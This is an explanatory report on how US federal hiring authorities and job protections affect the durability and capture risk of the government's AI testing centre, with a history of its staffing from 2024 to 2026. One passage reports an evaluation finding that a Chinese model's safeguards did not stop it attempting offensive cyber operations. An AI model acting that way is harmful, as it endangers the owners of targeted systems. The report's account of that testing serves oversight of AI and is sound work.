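# How Hiring Authorities Affect the Durability and Capture Risk of AI Safety Agencies

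## The kinds of federal appointment, and what durability and capture mean

A hiring authority is the legal power under which a government agency fills a post. It governs how the agency selects a person, and often sets how long that person may stay and who may dismiss them. These rules matter more than in most of government for the small public bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, because these bodies compete with AI companies for staff and their findings may be unwelcome to those companies or to the politicians in charge.

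The American body of this kind ("the US centre" for short) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then CAISSI in autumn 2026. Companies submit their models to it voluntarily.

### Why a few specialists matter

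The US centre has six small teams, according to NIST's recruitment page *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026. The cyber team measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. The chemistry and biology team tests models that predict or design biological molecules. The frontier assessment team runs tests with companies before they release a model, and builds software for running large evaluations at short notice. The other three teams cover agent security, field measurement and partnerships. None of the six was hiring at that date.

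Staff on these teams cannot easily do one another's jobs, and the government has few other people to call on. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, interviewed practitioners for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* and concluded that most American expertise in AI security is outside government. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while the federal teams are typically small and overextended. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance adds several months for those who need one, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take more than a year. LawAI was studying how to bring in outsiders during a crisis, but an agency that wants to replace someone who has resigned faces the same delays.

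So when someone leaves a team of a handful, the team loses more than one person's work. It probably also loses the unwritten reasons why its tests were designed as they were, the trust of counterparts at the companies, and a clearance that the successor must wait for. LawAI's own reasoning shows a limit to this argument, because AI changes so fast that the most current knowledge tends to belong to people working at the technical frontier. A specialist who stays in government for ten years may know the agency's tests better than anyone but still have outdated knowledge of the models.

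### Four questions about any appointment

The legal position of a federal job depends on four things: how the agency selected the person, how long the appointment lasts, who may end it early, and who pays the salary. The single words people often use to describe these jobs, such as "career", "political" or "term", usually cover only one of the four.

A job notice from CAISI for its frontier assessment team set separate terms for selection, length of appointment and removal. The centre recruited under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency fill shortage posts without rating and ranking the applicants. The appointment could run for up to four years without a new competition. A new employee might have to serve a one-year trial period, and would lose the job at the end of it without written certification that staying on "advances the public interest". CAISI used the same terms when it recruited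 for its agent security team.

Direct hire can lead to a permanent career, a fixed term or a job that a manager can end at short notice, so the hiring method alone does not determine how secure the job is. NIST's archived list of appointment types from 2012 includes direct hire among the ways into a permanent job. More recently, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, issued *Hiring Procedures for Positions in Schedule Policy/Career*, which covers direct hire for posts whose holders have no ordinary protection against dismissal.

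An organisation outside the government can pay for a federal appointment. NIST's 2012 list describes post-doctoral researchers who held federal appointments of up to two years while one such organisation, the National Research Council, covered the whole cost. The centre's applied systems team still takes part in that programme.

### The three services

Federal law divides about two million civilian employees of the executive branch into three services, which the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment* (2026) describes.

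The competitive service is the default. In the standard procedure, examiners score applicants on a 100-point scale, and those who score at least 70 are eligible. The agency then chooses from at least three names at the top of the list for each vacancy. A person hired into a continuing job this way serves a year of probation and gains full career status after three years. A career appointment has no end date and does not lapse when the president changes.

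Agencies can also make term appointments in the competitive service, which last more than one year but no more than four under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Temporary and Term Employment*. These appointments suit a special project or an unusual workload. NIST's list of reasons also includes uncertain future funding, which fits a young AI office well. The appointment ends automatically on its expiry date and gives the holder no competitive status, so they have no right to move to other competitive posts without a new open competition. Both rules appear in the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a reference site for customs traders.

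The excepted service takes in the posts that Congress, the president or OPM has exempted from the competitive rules. It held about a third of the executive branch workforce on OPM's 2018 figures. Its posts fall into lettered schedules, and the differences between them are large:

- Schedule A is for posts where ordinary examination is impracticable and the work is neither confidential nor policy-determining. Lawyers are the classic case. It also covers scientific experts, visiting university faculty and fellows. Unless a particular authority sets a limit, an agency may make the appointment permanent or temporary, under the rules in eCFR's *Excepted Service*.
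- Schedule C holds most political appointees below the top ranks of a department. They help determine policy or work in confidence with a senior official.
- Schedule G, which President Trump created in July 2025, is for political appointees who make or advocate policy.
- Schedule Policy/Career, first proposed in 2020 as Schedule F, contains career posts that influence policy, and its holders are at-will: a manager can remove them without the procedures and appeals that protect most career staff. The president moved about 8,000 posts into it in June 2026.

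Three smaller categories (Schedules B, D and E) cover certain specialists, students and recent graduates, and administrative law judges.

The managers above these ranks form the Senior Executive Service, which links political leaders to the permanent staff. In July 2026 it had 5,758 career members, 841 noncareer members and 48 members on limited terms, according to OPM data. Career members win their posts on merit, and an outside board certifies their qualifications. Agency heads choose noncareer members, subject to OPM's approval. The law reserves a post for career appointees when filling it with anyone else would put the government's impartiality, or public trust in that impartiality, at risk. The regulations give auditing and adjudication as examples, and certifying the results of AI tests arguably belongs with them.

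### Loans, consultants and part-time advisers

An agency can temporarily borrow staff from a university, nonprofit or similar body through an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment. The agency and the home institution can split the cost, and the person normally returns afterwards. For-profit companies cannot lend staff this way, which excludes the firms with much of the relevant expertise.

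An agency can hire an individual from such a firm as an expert or consultant for temporary or intermittent work, without a competitive hiring process. LawAI notes that these appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. This restriction is awkward for a testing team, because an outside expert may be most useful doing the team's daily work.

"Special government employee" is a legal status rather than a separate kind of job. It applies to a person whom the government expects to use for no more than 130 days in a year, and it brings lighter conflict-of-interest rules. A consultant may or may not hold this status, depending on expected days of service. The US centre's loosest options have been guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, which NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists alongside federal hiring as ways to take part.

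### The ordinary protection against dismissal

Job protection came to the civil service later than merit hiring, according to the history in OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the rule that put Schedule Policy/Career into effect. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive examinations but left most staff removable at will, though officials could not dismiss them for refusing political services. Congress required a reason and written notice for removals in 1912, gave veterans the right to appeal in 1944, and created the present system in 1978. In 1990 it extended that system to most excepted employees.

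Under the present procedure, the agency gives the employee at least 30 days' written notice with its reasons, and the employee has a reasonable time to answer and submit evidence. If the agency goes ahead, the employee may appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The agency must then prove to the Board that the conduct occurred, that it bears on the efficiency of the service, and that the penalty is reasonable. A separate procedure for poor performance also includes notice and appeal rights.

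Many people lack this protection. Competitive-service employees generally don't have it in their first year, and excepted employees usually wait two years, or one if they are veterans with hiring preference. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains a larger exclusion, which is that the law withholds this protection from excepted posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". That phrase covers Schedules C, G and Policy/Career. Noncareer senior executives can lose their posts at any time.

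Federal jobs have also become less secure in the first year. Under an April 2025 White House order, a probationer's job ends automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping the person will benefit the government, so an official can remove a new analyst by not signing the certification. OPM (2025) told agencies how to carry out this process. OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* allows appeals only on narrow grounds, chiefly partisan or marital-status discrimination, and excludes nearly all excepted staff in a trial period.

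Those appeals no longer go to the Board. Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026) reported at the end of July that OPM was taking over both probation cases and appeals against layoffs. The layoff change may matter more for a small technical unit, because a government can remove a whole team by abolishing its posts, without finding fault with any employee. In its guide to the new system, OPM (2026) promises to keep adjudicators separate from the officials whose decisions they review, and notes that the Board decided only 55.8 percent of its 2025 cases within 120 days. OPM's director, a presidential appointee, can still reopen a decision before it becomes final.

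The president has gained more control over the Board itself. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported that the Supreme Court refused to hear a dismissed Board member's case, a day after ruling that presidents may fire members of independent agencies. The administration has also dismissed some staff by relying directly on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported that a judge let one such employee's challenge proceed in December 2026. The table gives the rules in current statute and regulation, but the courts may change how much effect they have.

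| Appointment | Selection | Length | Removal | Appeal against dismissal | When the president changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, competitive service | Rated competition or direct hire | No end date | For cause, with notice and reply, after probation | To the Board after the first year | Stays |
| Term, competitive service | Rated competition or direct hire | Over one year, up to four | As for career staff; job also lapses on its end date | To the Board after the first year; none against expiry | Stays until the end date |
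| Schedule A | Agency's own process, no competitive examination | Permanent or time-limited | For cause after qualifying service | To the Board, usually after two years (one for preference-eligible veterans) | Stays |
| Schedule Policy/Career | Same method as before the post moved | Usually no end date | At will | None to the Board | Stays, but new leaders may dismiss |
| Schedules C and G | Choice of political leaders | No expectation of service beyond the administration | At will | None to the Board | Normally leaves |
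| Senior Executive Service, career | Merit competition and outside certification | No end date | Misconduct and similar grounds, or poor ratings | To the Board for misconduct; informal hearing only for poor ratings | Stays, though leaders may reassign |
| Senior Executive Service, noncareer | Agency head, with OPM approval | No fixed term | At any time | Generally none | Normally leaves |
| Expert or consultant | Direct choice of the agency | Temporary or intermittent | At the agency's discretion | Usually none | Stays if the agency still wants the work |
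| IPA assignment | Agreement with the home institution | Set in the agreement | Either side may end the loan | None against the end of the loan | Runs on unless one side ends it |

People debating staffing usually distinguish between career, political, excepted-service and term appointments, but these types can overlap, as the table shows. A term employee may be in the competitive service and, from the second year, have the same protection against dismissal as a permanent colleague. A lawyer under Schedule A is an excepted employee and may have full appeal rights and no end date. An analyst in Schedule Policy/Career is also an excepted employee, but has a career post with hardly any protection. A proposal to staff an AI agency "with excepted appointments" therefore gives some information about recruitment but almost none about tenure.

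### Durability and capture

Durability is an agency's ability to keep its expertise, methods and independence of judgment through changes of leadership and administration. Expertise is the easiest part to measure. One can list everyone who ran evaluations just before a transition, count how many remain a year or two later, and compare the losses by type of appointment. One also needs a baseline for normal turnover, because AI specialists change employers often under any president.

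A fair test of whether an agency has kept its methods would be to give a successor team an old evaluation and an old model and see whether it can reproduce the original result. Headcount is a poor guide to this, because an agency that documented its work might pass after losing half its staff, while one that relied on a single engineer's memory might fail after one resignation. Independence of judgment is harder to observe. The best evidence is who could change a technical report between draft and publication, and whether that changed under new leadership.

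Industry capture means that an agency's decisions favour the firms it oversees over its public purpose. Possible signs include dropping a test after a company objects, or reporting milder findings about companies where staff used to work or hope to work next. Agreement with a company doesn't prove capture, since the company may be right. Comparing the agency's findings with those of outside evaluators who tested the same model would provide better evidence. Some pressure to favour companies does not come from staffing. The Commerce Secretary has made the US centre the industry's primary point of contact in government, and the centre depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, however secure its employees' jobs are.

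Political capture means that an agency's technical findings change to suit those in office. Elected leaders are entitled to decide what an agency studies. In December 2025, for instance, the US centre's example projects included measuring foreign political bias in AI models. An administration may set that task for policy reasons, and a later one may drop it, without any capture. It would be capture if a model's score changed because an official wanted a different one. Researchers could look for this by rerunning published tests, or by checking whether conclusions about the same model shifted after an election without new evidence to explain it. Suppressed results are much harder to detect, because outsiders cannot rerun an evaluation that an agency's leaders never release, and the staff who know about it may depend on those leaders for their jobs.

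## What happened to the staff of the US centre for AI testing, 2024 to 2026

The US centre lost its first director early in 2025 and two more between April and July 2026. It has changed its name twice and, since June 2026, has published almost none of its test results. People who want quite different staffing systems all cite these events. Hiring law explains some of the events, but the centre's small budget, its lack of a founding statute and the decisions of senior officials explain more.

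### The founding team and the dispute over Paul Christiano

The Commerce Department set up the centre in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In April she added five more people, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Paul Christiano was to lead the work on AI safety, and Rob Reich became a senior adviser. Mark Latonero took charge of international engagement, Adam Russell became chief vision officer, and Mara Campbell combined the jobs of chief of staff and acting chief operating officer.

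It is hard to tell anyone's legal status from titles like these, but there are clues for two of the five. Reich was on public service leave from Stanford University (Axios, 2024), which suggests an IPA assignment or some other temporary arrangement. Christiano's post was "non-political" according to VentureBeat, so he would not be expected to leave with the administration, but he could have held a career, term or Schedule A appointment.

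Christiano had led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI models do what their developers intend. In March 2024, before the department had announced his appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. Some objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future should take priority. They feared these commitments would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that managers had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing. Raimondo herself reportedly chose him.

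The evidence for a staff revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources, and in April Ars Technica found no public announcement from any NIST employee considering resigning. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, and it is possible that no one left because of Christiano.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended Christiano's appointment in comments to VentureBeat. Kaushik thought Christiano was extremely qualified to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Biden's executive order had assigned to the institute. The order's deadlines also required fast hiring. Kaushik sympathised with the NIST scientists too, who had a tradition of careful measurement. The new institute was to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models, and nobody yet knew how to measure those risks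 well.

Hiring law matters more in this episode than in most of the later ones. The procedural complaint was about how Christiano was selected. An open, ranked competition might have addressed that complaint, but it would have taken longer and would not have satisfied anyone who objected to his philosophy.

Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. NIST staff had reportedly resisted his appointment, but by then he had outlasted the director in place when he joined and had worked under two administrations. He could stay because his post was non-political, but he also had to want to, and the new leaders had to leave him in place.

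### The losses of early 2025

Kelly left soon after the change of administration. It isn't clear what type of appointment she held. If it was political, she left as such appointees normally do. If it was a career post, she could formally have stayed, but protection against dismissal doesn't prevent resignation, and new leaders can reassign a senior executive.

The government then began dismissing probationary employees. Press reports in February 2025 said that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 of them, including some at the AI institute. The actual number seems to have been far lower. Longterm Wiki, a secondary reference site, puts the layoffs at 73 across all of NIST, but it gives that figure in the same sentence as the centre's renaming, so readers can easily mistake it for the centre's own losses. It is not known how many of those 73 people tested AI models.

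These dismissals are the clearest case in which who was at risk depended on legal status. New offices are especially exposed to this kind of cut. The institute was little more than a year old, so almost everyone it had recruited from outside government was still in a probationary or trial period, while an older NIST laboratory would have had mostly long-serving staff.

Permanent jobs would not have protected these recruits any better than fixed terms, because the first year is equally insecure in both. Length of service mattered more than type of appointment. An analyst who had completed probation at another federal agency before moving could have been safer than a new recruit doing the same work. A researcher on loan from a university would probably not have been on a list of probationers, although the government could have ended the loan.

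Even so, managers had some discretion. Christiano probably had less than a year of service when the dismissals began, and he kept his job.

When the administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre kept testing models (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*), although many observers had expected it to give up safety work and promote AI instead. In September 2025, it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in January 2026 that the old and new versions had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk.

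No type of appointment could have prevented the renaming, because Congress had not written the centre's name or duties into law and the department could change them by announcement. The staff who remained seem to have preserved much of the technical work anyway, which is probably the best evidence of durability in the centre's record. That evidence is limited, because the new leaders also wanted models tested, especially Chinese ones.

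### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the centre. He was out within days. The department and the press give different accounts of why.

Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by MeriTalk. Transformer also attributes his removal, four days into the job, partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

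The Commerce Department gave a blander account, which Mitchell reported on 23 April. It said Burns was still being onboarded when the department "decided to move in a different direction" and selected Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The Daily Signal, which published Mitchell's article, first wrote that Burns would leave the centre and then corrected the story, so it may have been unclear even then whether he had properly started.

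Both accounts may be partly true, since a person can work for four days while the paperwork is unfinished, but they differ on who made the decision. The department's account gives no reason for the change, so it does not contradict the reported reason.

Whether Burns was still onboarding or already employed makes little practical difference to his legal position. If his appointment had not taken effect, he had no federal job to protect. If it had, he was in his first week, and no ordinary appointment gives a newcomer full protection that early. Even a career member of the Senior Executive Service starts with a year of probation. To protect him, Congress would have had to create a director's post with a fixed term and limited grounds for removal. Courts might strike down such a law now that the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to fire members of independent agencies.

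The reports describe hostility to Anthropic rather than a general concern about conflicts of interest, although there is a reasonable argument against putting someone straight from the company in charge of testing its models. Christiano did not lose his post over his OpenAI background, but his job was more junior and he had been out of the company for longer. If researchers conclude that a former employer's quarrel with the president can end their government career in its first week, the centre will probably find it harder to recruit from the few firms whose staff know the most about frontier models.

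Fall had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. In May he announced expanded testing agreements with AI companies, which he said would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment", Axios reported. Later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website describing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer.

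Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been meant to be temporary, and that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That is possible, but the department had not described the appointment as temporary in April, when its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited public reporting in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The first news reports, Axios' *Scoop* and Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), described a resignation. In October CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, announced that it had hired Fall as a vice president.

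Nobody has published Fall's reasons for leaving or the legal terms of his appointment. If the post was temporary by design, he left because the department chose to fill a permanent need with a short appointment. If he left because he had too little influence, a right to appeal dismissal would not have kept him.

Raman became acting director when Fall left, three weeks after being sworn in as head of NIST. He now runs both the centre and NIST, which is many times larger. The department said in July that it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. The centre still had none on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

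The department replaced Burns with Fall within days, so it can evidently move fast when its leaders agree on a candidate. That makes slow federal hiring a poor explanation for this vacancy. The leaders may not agree this time, or the people they want may be turning the job down.

### The halt to published evaluations

In early June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. They described this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order, and they were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction, and Gizmodo summarised the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

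President Trump had signed that order on 2 June. It required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

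Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that the centre had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek. Khanna complained in an August letter that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study the subject and publish as appropriate.

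Despite the halt, the centre and its British counterpart released a preliminary joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. By November, though, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

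One consequence appeared after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on new Anthropic models and lifted them about two weeks later. Mitchell reported Anthropic's statement that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public heard a government laboratory's verdict from the company it had tested, without a report to check it against, though the company's account may well be accurate. Companies have a reason to share favourable results and keep quiet about the others.

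Greater job security would not have prevented the halt. Even a career scientist with full appeal rights has to follow a lawful instruction not to publish, and could be fired for cause for releasing a restricted report. Job security might make it easier to argue against the instruction internally. A legal duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details, would have protected publication more directly.

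Some secrecy is also defensible, because a precise account of how a model helps someone break into a computer network could help attackers. None of the reports alleges that officials changed a test result. The halt therefore does not prove political capture, but it has removed the material that outsiders would need to detect capture.

### What more money or a statute would have changed

In March 2024, Senator Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute. The centre's annual allocation in November 2026 was still $10 million, according to ABC News. Transformer's figure for the year is about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Britain's equivalent has several times either amount.

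The highest salary on the general federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. At that salary, $10 million would employ about 50 people, with nothing left for benefits, computing or travel. The median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000, according to the same report, which comes from a think tank close to President Trump. Bonuses can raise most federal employees' total pay only to about $250,000. A bigger budget would fund more posts and computing power, but without special pay authority the centre could not match companies' offers to individual researchers.

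Budget alone cannot explain the events of 2026. More money would not have kept Burns in the job or reversed the order to stop publishing. It probably would have made the centre less fragile by paying for a larger staff, which can keep working after a few departures and depends less on one or two well-known experts.

The centre's weak legal position explains more. Transformer points out that no law sets out its responsibilities, and that neither federal officials nor AI companies have to act on its advice. They could have ignored a team of fully protected career scientists just as easily. The centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government decided to restrict them, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. Yet the outcome seems to have depended on a contest between the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and other advisers.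 The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the centre was also missing from the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and access to advanced models.

Republicans as well as Democrats have wanted to make the centre more durable. Obernolte told a hearing in January that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to set up a new agency. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the same hearing that Congress should write the centre into law, though he wanted it to concentrate on standards. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise the centre and protect its current mission from political turnover. It fears that a later Democratic administration would redirect the work, as Democrats feared in 2025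 that a Republican one would.

Two proposals were circulating by July 2026. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put the centre's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, which existed only as a draft, would authorise $100 million, make the centre an independent office within the Commerce Department and have it license outside auditors of AI models.

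Writing the centre into law would make it harder for a secretary to abolish it or quietly hand its duties to someone else. It would affect staff indirectly, since candidates might be more willing to join an office they expect to exist in five years. But a statute that listed only the centre's present tasks would still let officials keep the director's post vacant, and would not oblige anyone to use the centre's findings.

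### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised the story, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, White House officials shared control of the centre for most or all of Fall's time as director, and the October plan extended an existing arrangement.

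In November, two former government officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The two stories may describe the same change at different stages. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress or the public to follow, because there is no published order setting out who may give the staff instructions or ask for changes to a report.

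Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's work, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. This would combine political and industry capture, since companies would exert pressure through elected leaders. The strongest evidence for the critics' concern is that Cairncross helped to stop the centre's publications and, under the October plan, would supervise three of its senior people.

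Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The events of the summer support this argument, because the centre had little influence from inside NIST. A testing team that can brief the president's advisers directly may prevent a bad decision that a published report would come too late to stop. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the appropriation and White House support would help only if it persuaded Congress to spend more.

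The White House may also be a less stable place for technical staff than it looks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had left for an outside advisory council early in 2026 and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. It also described a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. After Susie Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy as chief of staff, left that job, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reported on efforts to fill the gap. Technical staff who depend on a particular adviser for access could lose it when the adviser leaves, even without a change of president.

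The critics' argument about independence is stronger so far, because publication had not resumed by November. The claim that the centre has greater influence is plausible but untested. To support this claim, the centre would need to show that its results had changed a decision or that its budget had grown.

The names of the three officials are not public, so their types of appointment are unknown. The government could move them through a detail, a temporary assignment in which an employee works elsewhere but keeps the original post. Agencies can generally order a detail without the employee's consent, and the employee cannot appeal it to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Career status would therefore probably not have stopped the move, but it could matter afterwards. A career official on detail who refused to soften a finding would still have a job at NIST to return to, while an official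 who had given up that job for a White House appointment might not.

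## The case for protected career staff

People who want AI testing done by permanent employees, who can be dismissed only for cause, make two main arguments. The first is that such employees can report unwelcome findings without losing their jobs. The second is that they have a reason to spend years learning work that few employers outside government need, while someone who expects to leave soon does not. Both arguments grew out of a dispute about patronage that is much older than AI, and the second does not fit AI testing neatly.

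### Patronage and the Pendleton Act

For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the presidency gave federal jobs to its supporters, a practice known as the spoils system. New administrations often dismissed large numbers of employees to make room for them. In 1881, a man who believed his campaign work had earned him a federal job shot President James Garfield (Office of Personnel Management, 2024). Two years later, Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which required agencies to fill the posts it covered on merit. The act covered few posts at first but now covers nearly all career jobs.

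The Act's drafters deliberately said much less about dismissal. One of them, George William Curtis, argued that if the government tended the "front door" properly, the "back door" would take care of itself, because a president who could not give a vacancy to a supporter would have little reason to create one. Curtis also feared that a "virtual trial at law" before every dismissal would protect incompetent clerks. But in 1897 President McKinley ordered managers to have just cause for dismissals and to put their charges in writing, and Congress later made similar requirements law.

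Curtis's argument works less well for an AI testing agency. A president might fire an evaluator just to stop a finding, without caring who got the job next. Merit hiring would do little to weaken that motive, so the evaluator would also need some protection against dismissal.

The best-known evidence for the Pendleton Act comes from the Post Office, where *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) found fewer delivery errors after the reform. But patronage did not ruin every agency, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* shows with the Steamboat Inspection Service, a technical safety body. Politicians took it for granted that an expert should run it, even while they filled thousands of Post Office jobs with loyalists. One expert, Uhler, learned of his appointment only when the offer arrived. An agency can therefore stay competent without job protection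 if its political leaders want the work done well, and protection matters most when they don't.

### The reasoning of the 2024 rule

The April 2024 rule was meant to stop agencies from removing career employees' job protection by reclassifying their posts. It let employees keep the rights they had earned if an agency moved them against their will. A different rule replaced it in 2026, but the 2024 document still sets out the case for protection in detail.

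OPM argued that an employee's security should depend on conduct and performance, not on whether the job touches on policy. Career staff carry knowledge from one administration to the next and train newcomers, while incoming political appointees often lack that knowledge. Career staff can also give frank advice, because disagreeing with the leadership is not misconduct under the law, although an employee who refuses a lawful instruction can lose the job. An association of administrative law judges supported the rule by quoting Alexander Hamilton: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

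Suppose the president praises an AI company, and a week later an evaluator finds that the company's model can help a novice make a pathogen. If the evaluator is at-will, an official can dismiss them with little or no explanation. A political motive would then be hard to prove, and the public might never learn of the dispute. If the evaluator has full protection, the agency has to state its reasons in writing and prove them on appeal. Some officials would still dismiss the evaluator, but they would have to invent a reason and defend it.

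OPM also argued that the rule would help with recruitment. Agencies had told OPM that they were losing scientific and technical staff faster than they could replace them, and stable employment is one of the few advantages the government has over private employers. One commenter, an engineer with experience in software and data science, had long wanted a federal job because the civil service was apolitical and well protected. Such comments show that some technical people value security, but not how many, because people who comment on a personnel rule are not a representative sample of engineers.

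### Why people invest in expertise

Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, connects job security to competence in *The Civil Service as a Problem-Solving Institution* (2025). He argues that many of the skills civil servants develop have limited value in the private sector, so employees are less likely to make the effort to learn them if they could easily be fired next year or if their leaders ignore expert advice. In his view, a government has to offer both stability and some influence to get expert staff.

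Moynihan takes this argument from the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, who first set it out as a formal model in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In the model, a legislature and an official interact over two periods. In each period the official chooses a policy, and the result depends on that policy and on events no one controls. The legislature sets the official's discretion, which is how far the official may move policy to either side of a default.

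Officials come in two types, and only the official knows which type they are. "Slackers" care only about pay. "Zealots" also care about the results of policy, and they want something a little different from what the legislature wants. The steps in the first period are as follows:

1. The legislature sets the official's discretion.
2. The official decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert. An expert learns what outside events will do before choosing a policy, and a non-expert has to guess.
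3. The official chooses a policy within the permitted range.
4. The official decides whether to stay or to take a better-paid job elsewhere. An official who wants to stay may still lose the post.

If the official keeps the post, the legislature knows whether they are an expert when it decides how much discretion to give them in the second period. Otherwise, a newcomer takes over.

Slackers never become experts in this model. Expertise brings them no extra pay, and they leave after the first period because other jobs pay more. A zealot becomes an expert if

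(1 − pq)G₁ + p(G₂ − d) ≥ c.

Here c is the cost of learning, p is the chance of keeping the job, q is the share of zealots among recruits, and d is how much more the outside job pays. G₁ is the value of expertise to the zealot in the first period. G₂ is how much more the zealot values the second period's policy when the zealot is in charge as an expert than when an uninformed newcomer is. The pq term reflects free-riding, since a zealot who leaves may be replaced by another who will do the expert work.

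Tenure raises p, which makes learning more worthwhile. Discretion raises G₁ and G₂, because knowing what will happen is useful only to someone who is allowed to act on it. Gailmard and Patty show that a government needs both to get experts. In their model, the result is otherwise a "regime of clerkship", in which nobody learns much and everyone leaves early. Tenure and discretion together make possible "politicized competence", in which the zealots become experts and try to stay.

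### A worked example

Suppose the legislature wants a result of 0 and a zealot wants 1. Outside events can push the result anywhere from -10 to 10, with every value equally likely. The legislature's best choice is then to let officials adjust policy by up to 9 units in either direction.

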